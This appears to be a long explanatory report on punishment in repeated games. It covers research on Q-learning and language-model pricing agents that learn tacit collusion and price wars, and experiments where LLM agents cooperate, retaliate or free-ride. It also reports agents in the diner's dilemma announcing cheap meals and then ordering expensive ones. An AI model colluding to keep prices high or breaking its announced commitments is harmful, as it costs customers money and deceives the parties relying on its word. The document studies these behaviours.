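The first version of the audit, released in March 2026, reported a decline in cooperation that was caused mostly by a software fault. Some models reached their limit of 1,024 tokens (units of text) before answering, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. With those moves included, cooperation appeared to fall to 76 percent. The other models in those games also faced defections that Kimi K2 had not chosen. An operator who suspended agents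 based on this log would have punished Kimi K2 in 78 percent of its rounds for running out of tokens.

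## Do pricing algorithms learn finite punishments on their own?

Theorists and operators designed most of the punishments described so far. Researchers have also studied whether software learns to punish on its own, most closely in pricing. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. A price cut is a defection because it takes customers from the other seller, and a price war is the punishment. Online sellers can usually see each other's prices, so faulty signals rarely cause price wars between them.

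### Learning to charge high prices

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error what each action is worth. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

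new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest result. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to gather experience, and does so less often as training goes on. Nothing in the method refers to competitors or retaliation.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of these programs compete in a simulated market. Each firm sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make, and the cheaper firm attracted more customers but not all of them. The firms chose simultaneously from 15 prices, and δ was 0.95. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells.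 The table shows profits calculated from the demand formula.

| Prices | Profit per firm, per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.78, a common result of training | 0.323 |
| Both charge 1.93, the monopoly price | 0.337 |
| One cuts from 1.78 to 1.61, the other stays | 0.355 and 0.228 |

The competitive price is the equilibrium price when firms interact for only one period, and the monopoly price maximizes their joint profit. Training took about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting. By the end of it, the firms were earning 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive ones.

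Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish, and they did much worse, earning only slightly more than competitive profits. Programs with memory but a δ of 0.35 earned only 16 percent of the extra profit. Both results are roughly what the theory predicts, and they suggest that the high prices depended at least partly on the future consequences of a price cut.

### A price war in slow motion

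To see those consequences, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let it follow its learned strategy again. For pairs that had settled on 1.78, the average sequence was as follows.

1. The forced firm cuts its price, and its rival is still charging 1.78.
2. In the next period, the rival cuts its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The size of the original cut makes almost no difference. The forced firm also charges a low price, just above its rival's.
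3. Both firms raise their prices gradually. In most cases, they are back where they started after five to seven periods.

The cut lowered the forced firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Punishment didn't have to be severe to make the cut unprofitable. A firm that cuts its price to 1.61 gains 0.032 in one period, but it would lose 0.100 in a single period with both firms at the competitive price. Prices stayed above the competitive level during the price wars, but the wars lasted longer than one period.

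None of the programs learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the programs experimented at random during training, and under grim trigger any experiment would have started an endless price war, just as a false alarm would. The price wars the programs did learn resemble Abreu's stick-and-carrot punishments, but they begin more mildly and end more gradually.

Theory and later simulations have produced similar patterns. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms play grim trigger, and others under which they drop to the competitive price after a deviation and then raise prices again. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), the simulated sellers could see whether demand was high or low. After a price cut, which was rarely profitable, both sellers charged low prices at either level of demand and then went back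 to cooperating.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

A firm might keep its price high because it expects retaliation, or because it never learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues reported one observation that counts against the second explanation. After a small price cut, for example from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. If prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level, they would not be expected to fall further first.

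In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same price wars. They then switched learning off, ran further tests, and concluded that the programs had not learned a punishment mechanism.

One test forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival still dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price rises. The rival's price cut could still be a punishment, even though the rise helped it, because Abreu's simple strategies also punish departures that help the other player. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also acknowledge that a trigger rule may respond to upward moves.

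They also traced where each pair would go from all 225 possible combinations of past prices. In 89 percent of pairs, every combination led back to the same price or cycle of prices. They argue that the return after a cut doesn't show that a punishment has ended, because these pairs would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result in 92 percent of their sessions, and took it as evidence that the programs could restart cooperation.

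This test can't distinguish between the two readings, because finite punishment also leads back to cooperation after any history. Trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials and took 5 periods on average, compared with 70 percent and 14 periods for pairs of random tables, so training clearly had some effect.

Pricing programs that had learned to cooperate in pairs did badly when matched with programs from other pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The original pairs averaged 0.67, while rematched pairs averaged 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues rematched programs with learning still on, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. The programs had therefore learned a convention for one partner rather than a general rule for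 responding to cheating. They may still punish cheating by that partner, since finite punishment depends on a shared norm.

The result was similar against a rival scripted to play grim trigger. The rival began by cooperating, but 77 percent of the trained programs undercut it within four periods and then faced the competitive price forever.

The most damaging test is whether a trained program could do better against its own partner. Calvano and colleagues forced a program to cut its price once, then let it return to its learned strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the best possible plan, which can set every later price based on how the partner will react. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both programs were already playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

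With discounting, checking one-round deviations is enough to rule out longer profitable ones only if one checks them after every history. A firm that cuts its price and then follows a poor strategy through the price war may lose, even if a better strategy would have made the cut profitable. The learned price wars therefore deter a single cut but not a competitor that plans ahead.

The size of the gap is less certain. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both programs played a best reply along the usual path, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that measure as covering changes to one price at a time. They also trained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, and the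 calculation assumes that the partner has stopped learning.

The programs don't exploit the opportunity because their learning is incomplete. As they experiment less, they stop visiting most of the table, so many of their estimates rest on little or no experience. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs price competitively if they also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs keep prices high without any punishment because their estimation errors move together.

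The best evidence that the programs retaliate is that they cut prices by more than ordinary competition would explain. A firm that cares only about this period's profit will also lower its price somewhat when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a firm would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the rival's cut. Q-learning firms lowered theirs by 130 percent of the rival's cut, and the rival lost by cutting.

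### Faster learning, less reliable punishment

At one price change per hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) therefore tested a faster method called soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks instead of a table, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of algorithms learned to support high prices with punishments within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years at the same rate.

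The method was less reliable than Q-learning. The firms earned on average about 30 percent of the extra profit from monopoly prices, and only 36 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. When a cut was profitable, the gain was usually at most 1 percent.

Frick also tried a different method, proximal policy optimization. Programs trained this way reached more than 80 percent of the extra profit in around 5,000 periods, but they charged high prices whatever the other firm did, so they would not have punished a cheat. Anyone looking only at prices and profits would have taken them for the more successful cartel.

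### Language models that set prices

A language model can start setting prices without any such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two agents running GPT-4 in a version of the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received the prices and its own results from up to 100 earlier periods, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

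Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, and the agents charged more than the competitive price under both. Under the prompt that stressed long-run profit, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in ordinary price changes. Under the long-run-profit prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent less if its rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period. Because agents also tended to stay near their own last price, about half of that reduction carried over to each following period, so most of it was gone within a few periods. Under the other prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider these results consistent with punishments that fade over time.

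That evidence is weak, because a 10 percent response is smaller than what Tran and Yu expect from a firm that isn't punishing. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a firm may respond differently to everyday price movements than to a sudden cut.

There is better evidence that the agents tried to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, it raised its price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes an agent that priced just below its rival and wrote that this would avoid a potential price war. However, an agent can try to avoid retaliation that its rival would never carry out. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one.

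Tran and Yu tested retaliation directly by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a period. They used the same random draws in both versions, so any lasting difference should come from the cut, apart from some noise in the models' answers. Only one of the nine models they prompted to set prices punished the cut. The table compares some of their agents, with profits on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly.

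| Agent | Share of the cut that the rival follows one period later | Does the most profitable one-period cut pay? | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 130% | No | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 9% | Yes | −0.21 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 23% | Unclear | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 101% | Unclear | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0% | Unclear | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0% | Yes | 0.96 |
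| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 100% | No | 0.96 |

GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cut almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Its average profit was low because its prices were often above the monopoly level.

The last two rows show that profits are a poor guide to whether a model has learned to punish. The model that trained against tit-for-tat kept its price high because it learned that cutting was a bad idea. It never learned to retaliate, so two copies of it could exploit each other freely. The model that trained against an undercutting rival learned to match cuts. When it played a copy of itself, a 10 percent cut lowered prices for much longer than the roughly seven periods of the Q-learning price wars. The punishment was also unreliable. A 10 percent cut lost money in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent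 were still profitable.

None of the trained language models learned to answer the undercutting rival with a longer price war, though this would have deterred the rival and been profitable. They hardly ever tried one during training. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the model learned them, but in three of four runs it used them only in situations much like those where they had been forced. The model is very small, so a larger one might explore more or generalize better.

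The information agents get also affects whether they keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price each period and saw the full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a mixture of prices for many periods at a time moved toward the competitive price. An agent that can't tell when its rival cut prices has little basis for retaliating.

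### Evidence from real markets

The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Frick describes a study by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by almost a third when a station and its nearby competitors all adopted pricing algorithms. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted one but its competitors did not. The increase took a couple of years, which would fit algorithms gradually learning to cooperate.

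Sales data rarely show whether pricing algorithms punish each other, because they record the prices that firms charged and seldom reveal how a rival would have responded to a price cut that nobody made. Even a price war in the data could be ordinary competition rather than punishment.

Businesses are handing more pricing decisions to software. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His point was about companies understanding their pricing software, whether or not it retaliates.

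Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover retaliation between programs that never communicate. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities and courts could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's market. There they could force a price cut, which is missing from the sales data, and see whether the algorithm retaliates. If it does, they could try to change that behavior. If high prices depend on a convention between two particular programs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect a new competitor or retraining to break that convention, at least until the programs learn a new one.

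## Do language-model agents punish, forgive and respond to punishment?

In the pricing tests, most language models do not punish a price cut. They retaliate more readily in other two-player games, though it is harder to tell whether they take future rounds into account when they do.

### A forced betrayal and an apology

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) forced one agent to betray another and recorded the response. Both agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and competed in a Cournot market where the price was 15 minus total output.

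| Situation | Outputs | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
| Cooperation | 3.75 and 3.75 | 28.1 and 28.1 |
| One agent cheats | 5.625 and 3.75 | 31.6 and 21.1 |

Both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. In round 6, the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, and the other quickly retaliated by raising its output to 5. In round 7, they made the offender apologize by producing only 2.5, and the other agent quickly forgave it and went back to 3.75.

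The agent lost nothing by retaliating, because producing 5 earned it more in that round than staying at 3.75 would have, whether its rival kept cheating or returned to cooperation. The test therefore shows that the agent stops cooperating with a cheat, but not that it would give up points to punish one, as the column player must in the costly-punishment game.

One round in which both agents produce 5 wouldn't deter cheating either, because the offender gains 3.5 points by cheating and loses only 3.1 in that round. Deterrence takes at least two such rounds. An offender that apologizes by producing 2.5 while the other agent produces 5 loses more, 9.4 points compared with cooperation. But the researchers scripted the apology, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have forgiven a rival that simply returned to 3.75.

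Cooperation also broke down near the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. Yao and colleagues estimate that the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff fell from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0. They model this weight as falling in proportion to the number of rounds left. But a late collapse fits the figures better than a steady decline, because in a ten-round game their rule would already cap the weight at 0.6 in round 5, when their own estimate was 1.

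These figures describe single sequences of moves, not averages over many runs. The agent may also have retaliated because its prompt told it to. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print, written for a related bidding game, tells the agent to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round, and the market game may have used a similar prompt.

### How often models forgive

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides broader evidence from a benchmark of 25 models. The table shows how often some of them cooperated right after their partner cooperated or defected.

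| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The two Claude models date from February 2026, while GPT-4.1 is about a year and a half old and Llama 3.3 is almost two years old. Affonso compares the Claude models to tit-for-tat and some of Google's models, which almost never forgave, to grim trigger. Those Google models cooperated through round 9 and then defected in round 10. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, so a partner would have had no reason to cooperate with it.

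Affonso argues that a little forgiveness keeps the Claude models from getting stuck in mutual defection. But at a forgiveness rate of 4.5 percent per round, the first forgiving move would take 22 rounds on average, more than twice the length of a ten-round match.

The percentages also can't show how long a model punishes. A player who punishes for one round and a player who punishes for five both defect right after a defection. To measure k, a researcher has to make the partner defect once and then keep cooperating, and count the rounds until the model cooperates again.

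### Ten rounds of broken promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether repeated play makes agents more honest. They used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now between 8 and 18 months old. Five agents played together for ten rounds, with 20 trials of each combination of game and models. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced an action to the group, acted, and then rated each other's trustworthiness. The ratings went into their next planning prompt.

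One of the six games was the diner's dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Everyone gets 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. If only one agent orders the expensive meal, it gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Whatever the others order, an agent does better by ordering the expensive meal.

Repetition reduced deception in some games but not in others. The table shows how often agents acted against their own announcements in groups where every agent ran the same model.

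| Game | Model | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% in round 2, then 12–28% |
| Diner's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Public goods game | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 97–100% | 1–10% near the end |
| Volunteer's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 33–38% from round 5 |

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses unless at least one agent gives up some of its own payoff. Shi and colleagues think GPT-5.2 learned in this game that it could leave that sacrifice to others.

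Agents can become honest without cooperating. When Claude and GPT agents played the diner's dilemma together, about 90 percent of them at first announced cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meals truthfully. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they earned 2 points in every round, the payoff when everyone defects. Broken promises can also be harmless. Groups of five Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 points.

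A lone Llama agent did much worse. Among four GPT agents it averaged 0.82 while they averaged 2.37, and among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama acted as if the others' announcements were commitments, while the other models treated announcements as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

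Any diner can guarantee 2 points by always ordering the expensive meal, so 2 is the minmax payoff. Llama earned less than this, which cannot happen in any equilibrium of the repeated game. If it had stopped cooperating, it would have raised its own payoff and lowered the others'. Apart from the rules of the game, the planning prompt describes earlier rounds but not later ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning from bad past results than about responding to the threat of future punishment.

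### When people can pay to punish

In a five-player game, an agent that stops cooperating hurts everyone. Economists use the public goods game to study more targeted punishments. In the usual version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains 1.6 tokens but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4.

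If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 44. Contributing is therefore cooperative, and keeping the tokens is free riding.

In the version with punishment, players see what everyone contributed and can then spend tokens to reduce each other's earnings. Each token spent removes 3 from the chosen player. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so, and four tokens of punishment cancel that gain. The penalty comes in the same round as the offense, so discounting doesn't weaken it.

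People contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares language models with people in experiments by Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and others. In those experiments, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

Players who care only about their own tokens would never punish in round 10, because punishing costs a token and there is no later round in which to benefit. By backward induction, they wouldn't punish or contribute earlier either. People punish anyway, so their threats deter free riding even though subgame perfection rules those threats out. In some societies, however, people also punish high contributors, which undermines cooperation.

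### Models that can punish contribute less

Teo gave the same game to Qwen 2.5 models from September 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions with a neutrally worded prompt. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Correlation between punishment received and given |
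|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | 0.04 |

Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every model size, and agents that were punished didn't retaliate. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest model punished mainly low contributors. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. When the program couldn't read an agent's answer, it recorded zero punishment, so agents may have tried to punish more than it recorded.

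The prompts make the result hard to interpret. Teo's appendix, which is meant to reproduce every prompt, contains no contribution prompt that mentions punishment, and the history in the printed prompts lists only contributions and earnings. If agents in the punishment condition saw these prompts, the threat of punishment couldn't deter them because they didn't know about it, and they could notice a penalty only as an unexplained drop in their earnings. Teo also doesn't report whether punished agents contributed more in the next round, which would be the most direct measure of their response.

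*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found similar results in a larger comparison of twelve open models, most released in 2024 or 2025, under nearly the same rules. Adding punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. With the typical model, agents bought punishment in almost every run. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in two Qwen3 models that never bought any. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether punishment discouraged contributions or low contributions provoked punishment.

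### Free riding by reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to face sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group without sanctions or a group whose members received 20 extra tokens to spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment removed 3 tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on reward added 1. The prompts explained the rules without setting a goal.

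| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |

Reasoning models such as o1-mini contributed less than non-reasoning models. But o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time, so much of its free riding took place where nobody could punish it and doesn't show that it ignores punishment. The o3-mini agents at medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens.

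Llama 3.3 agents contributed as much as people did but rarely punished anyone, preferring to give rewards. We therefore don't know what they would do if a free rider joined them. The experiment also gave agents new identifiers each round, so they couldn't keep punishing a particular offender over several rounds.

These models are now between 20 months and almost two and a half years old, and the contrast between reasoning models and others no longer holds for some newer ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In single-round games, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether they reasoned or not. On a scale where 0 percent is the payoff from universal defection and 100 percent is the payoff from full cooperation, average payoffs rose from 7 to 59 percent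 when the same partners met repeatedly. The agents were told to maximize their own points, and they often justified cooperation by its effect on those points.

### Talking as well as punishing

Agents may also be able to cooperate by telling each other what they plan to do. Madmoun and Lahlou (*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, 2025) let models in groups of four send each other a one-word message before each decision. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all now almost two years old or older. In a stag hunt, where hunters succeed only if they hunt together, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent. No hunter gains by leaving a hunt that everyone else has joined, so the agents needed to coordinate but did not need to deter defection.

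In a ten-round public goods game with punishment, the temptation to free ride remained, and messages had mixed effects.

| Value of each contributed token to the group | Messages allowed | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 tokens | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 tokens | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 tokens | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 tokens | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At 1.6 tokens, agents contributed more but ended up poorer. Higher contributions increase the group's total, so the agents must have lost the difference through punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signaled cooperation became targets of exploitation and punishment. At 4 tokens, a contributor in a group of four gets the whole token back and so loses nothing by contributing. The perfect cooperation in the last row is therefore little evidence of deterrence.

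Advice in the prompt had a large effect too. Some agents first played short games, in which defection is often the best choice, and then read lessons another model had written about those games. They earned 27 percent less in the public goods game than agents with no such training. Agents that played the same short games but read generic advice instead of the lessons earned more than the untrained agents.

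### Imitation or calculation?

The folk theorem assumes that players choose best replies. No sanction, however long, can deter an agent that ignores it. An agent can also retaliate without any calculation, because its training text contains much advice to play tit-for-tat. Such an agent's threat may still deter others, as people's costly punishments do, but the agent won't adjust the punishment when the payoffs or the prospects of future interaction change.

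Researchers can test whether a model is imitating familiar play by altering a well-known game. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) flipped the payoff table of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o never defected in the first round of the normal game. With the flipped table, it defected in the first round in 35 percent of games when it reasoned before choosing and in 70 percent when it didn't. Mistral-Nemo's choices hardly changed, and its written reasoning recommended cooperation without examining the new payoffs.

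Bin Tareaf ran a similar test with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer. Normally both players get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who rejects a low offer gives up points to punish the proposer. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it gained by rejecting any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, rejected offers below 40 points and accepted those above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

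Other results suggest that models respond to general features of a game without working through it. The largest model Teo tested contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when told there was an 80 percent chance of another round than when told there would be ten rounds. But when told that the current round was the last, it kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. In Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was always more profitable, three of ten models still defected in the final round.

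### Varying the punishment and the future separately

An experiment could test whether a model calculates or imitates by pairing it with a scripted partner that punishes any defection for k rounds. The prompt would state this rule and the chance of another round. With the standard payoffs, an agent that calculates correctly should behave as follows.

| Rounds of punishment (k) | 40% chance of another round | 55% | 70% | 90% |
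|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Endless | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

An agent that plays tit-for-tat would cooperate in all sixteen cases, because its partner never defects first. An agent that considers only the current round would defect in all sixteen. An agent that has learned to cooperate when the future is longer, but doesn't work out the consequences, would change its behavior from left to right but not from top to bottom. Varying only the chance of continuation therefore can't distinguish this agent from one that calculates.

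Several studies have varied the future:

- Tewolde and colleagues tried continuation chances of 70, 80 and 90 percent in a prisoner's dilemma and found little difference in cooperation between repeated partners. Their payoffs give the same thresholds as the standard game, so even a two-round punishment deters defection at all three values. A calculating agent wouldn't have changed its behavior either.
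- *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used a wider range. When the chance of another round fell to 25 percent, Gemini always defected, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. With the standard payoffs, defection is the better choice there.
- *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where agents pay to help others and share gossip about them. Most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more at higher values.
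- Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, designed a comparison between games that end at random and games of known length with the same expected number of rounds. This separates uncertainty about the end from the length of the game, a distinction that Pechon-Elkins and Chun couldn't test because their prompts didn't give the total.

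None of these papers also varied the length of the punishment, k. *The Memory Curse* and *CoopEval* varied how many past rounds agents could see, which is a different variable. The resilient cooperators in *SODE* used short punishments, but their prompt also asked for general goodwill. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer. It has a DeepSeek reasoning model play against tit-for-tat and grim trigger without being told their names. But those opponents also differ in how a defector can regain cooperation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of k. No published experiment appears to have varied k and the chance of continuation independently.

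Such an experiment would need to give the actions unfamiliar names and list them in random order. In Bin Tareaf's tests, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, a larger effect than many changes in incentives would be expected to have.

The study would also need to test the punisher separately. In the costly-punishment game, the researchers could make the row player cheat and state that play returns to the agreement only after both players complete one round of punishment. A column player that calculates its payoffs should punish when the chance of another round is 50 percent and refuse when it is 20 percent, since the threshold is 2/7, or about 29 percent. An agent that punishes out of habit would punish in both cases.

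## Can finite punishment hold agents to bad outcomes?

Under the folk theorem, repeated play can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the minmax payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, even the worst of these outcomes is slightly better than permanent defection. In other games, the minmax payoff is far below the one-round equilibrium. Players can then use punishment to hold each other to an outcome that they all dislike and that none of them would choose in a single round.

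### A hundred thermostats

A thought experiment posted online in 2023 imagines 100 prisoners who control the temperature of their prison. Every ten seconds, each prisoner sets a dial between 30 and 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and each prisoner's payoff is minus that temperature.

In a single round, everyone sets 30, because lowering a dial cools the place whatever the others do. In the repeated game, they can instead spend eternity at 99 degrees by following this rule:

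1. Everyone starts by setting 99.
2. If anyone sets a dial below the level the rule calls for, everyone sets 100 in the next round.
3. Otherwise, everyone sets 99 in the next round.

A player who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees for one round, but the next round is then at 100 degrees instead of 99. The 1-degree loss is larger than the 0.69-degree gain, so a patient player doesn't turn the dial down.

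The 99-degree outcome narrowly meets the theorem's conditions. If the other 99 players set 100, a player who sets 30 gets 99.3 degrees, so the minmax payoff is −99.3. At 99 degrees, each player's payoff is −99, which is 0.3 higher.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Several people who discussed the example online couldn't see why anyone would punish a player for cooling the room. Some objected that the threat isn't credible, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Whether the objection is right depends on what happens to a player who refuses to join the punishment.

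They are right about a version in which everyone sets 100 forever after the first low setting. Any player could then turn down to 30, enjoy 99.3 degrees instead of 100, and suffer no further consequences. But under the rule above, refusing to set 100 counts as a new offense and brings another round at 100. Refusing gains 0.7 degrees now and loses 1 degree a round later, so the threat is credible if

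0.7 ≤ δ × 1, which gives δ ≥ 0.7.

Deterring players from breaking the agreement itself requires only δ ≥ 0.69, so the strategies are subgame-perfect for δ ≥ 0.7. If δ is the chance of another round, the players need to expect just 3.3 rounds, or about 33 seconds.

One commenter doubted that a rule against non-punishers could work, because no threat can make a player worse off than 99.3 degrees. That limit applies to the discounted average over the whole future, so a single round may be hotter. A punishment consists of one round at 100 degrees and then 99 forever, which gives a discounted average of 99 + (1 − δ) degrees. This is no worse than 99.3 exactly when δ is at least 0.7. As with Abreu's stick and carrot, players accept the bad round because something better follows, in this case 99 degrees.

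The restart matters more than the length of the punishment. The table shows what a player gets by setting 30 in every round while the others follow different versions of the rule.

| Response to a low setting | Long-run average for a player who always sets 30 | Subgame-perfect with discounting? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for one round, then 99 whatever happens | 98.81 | No |
| 100 for two rounds, then 99 whatever happens | 98.97 | No |
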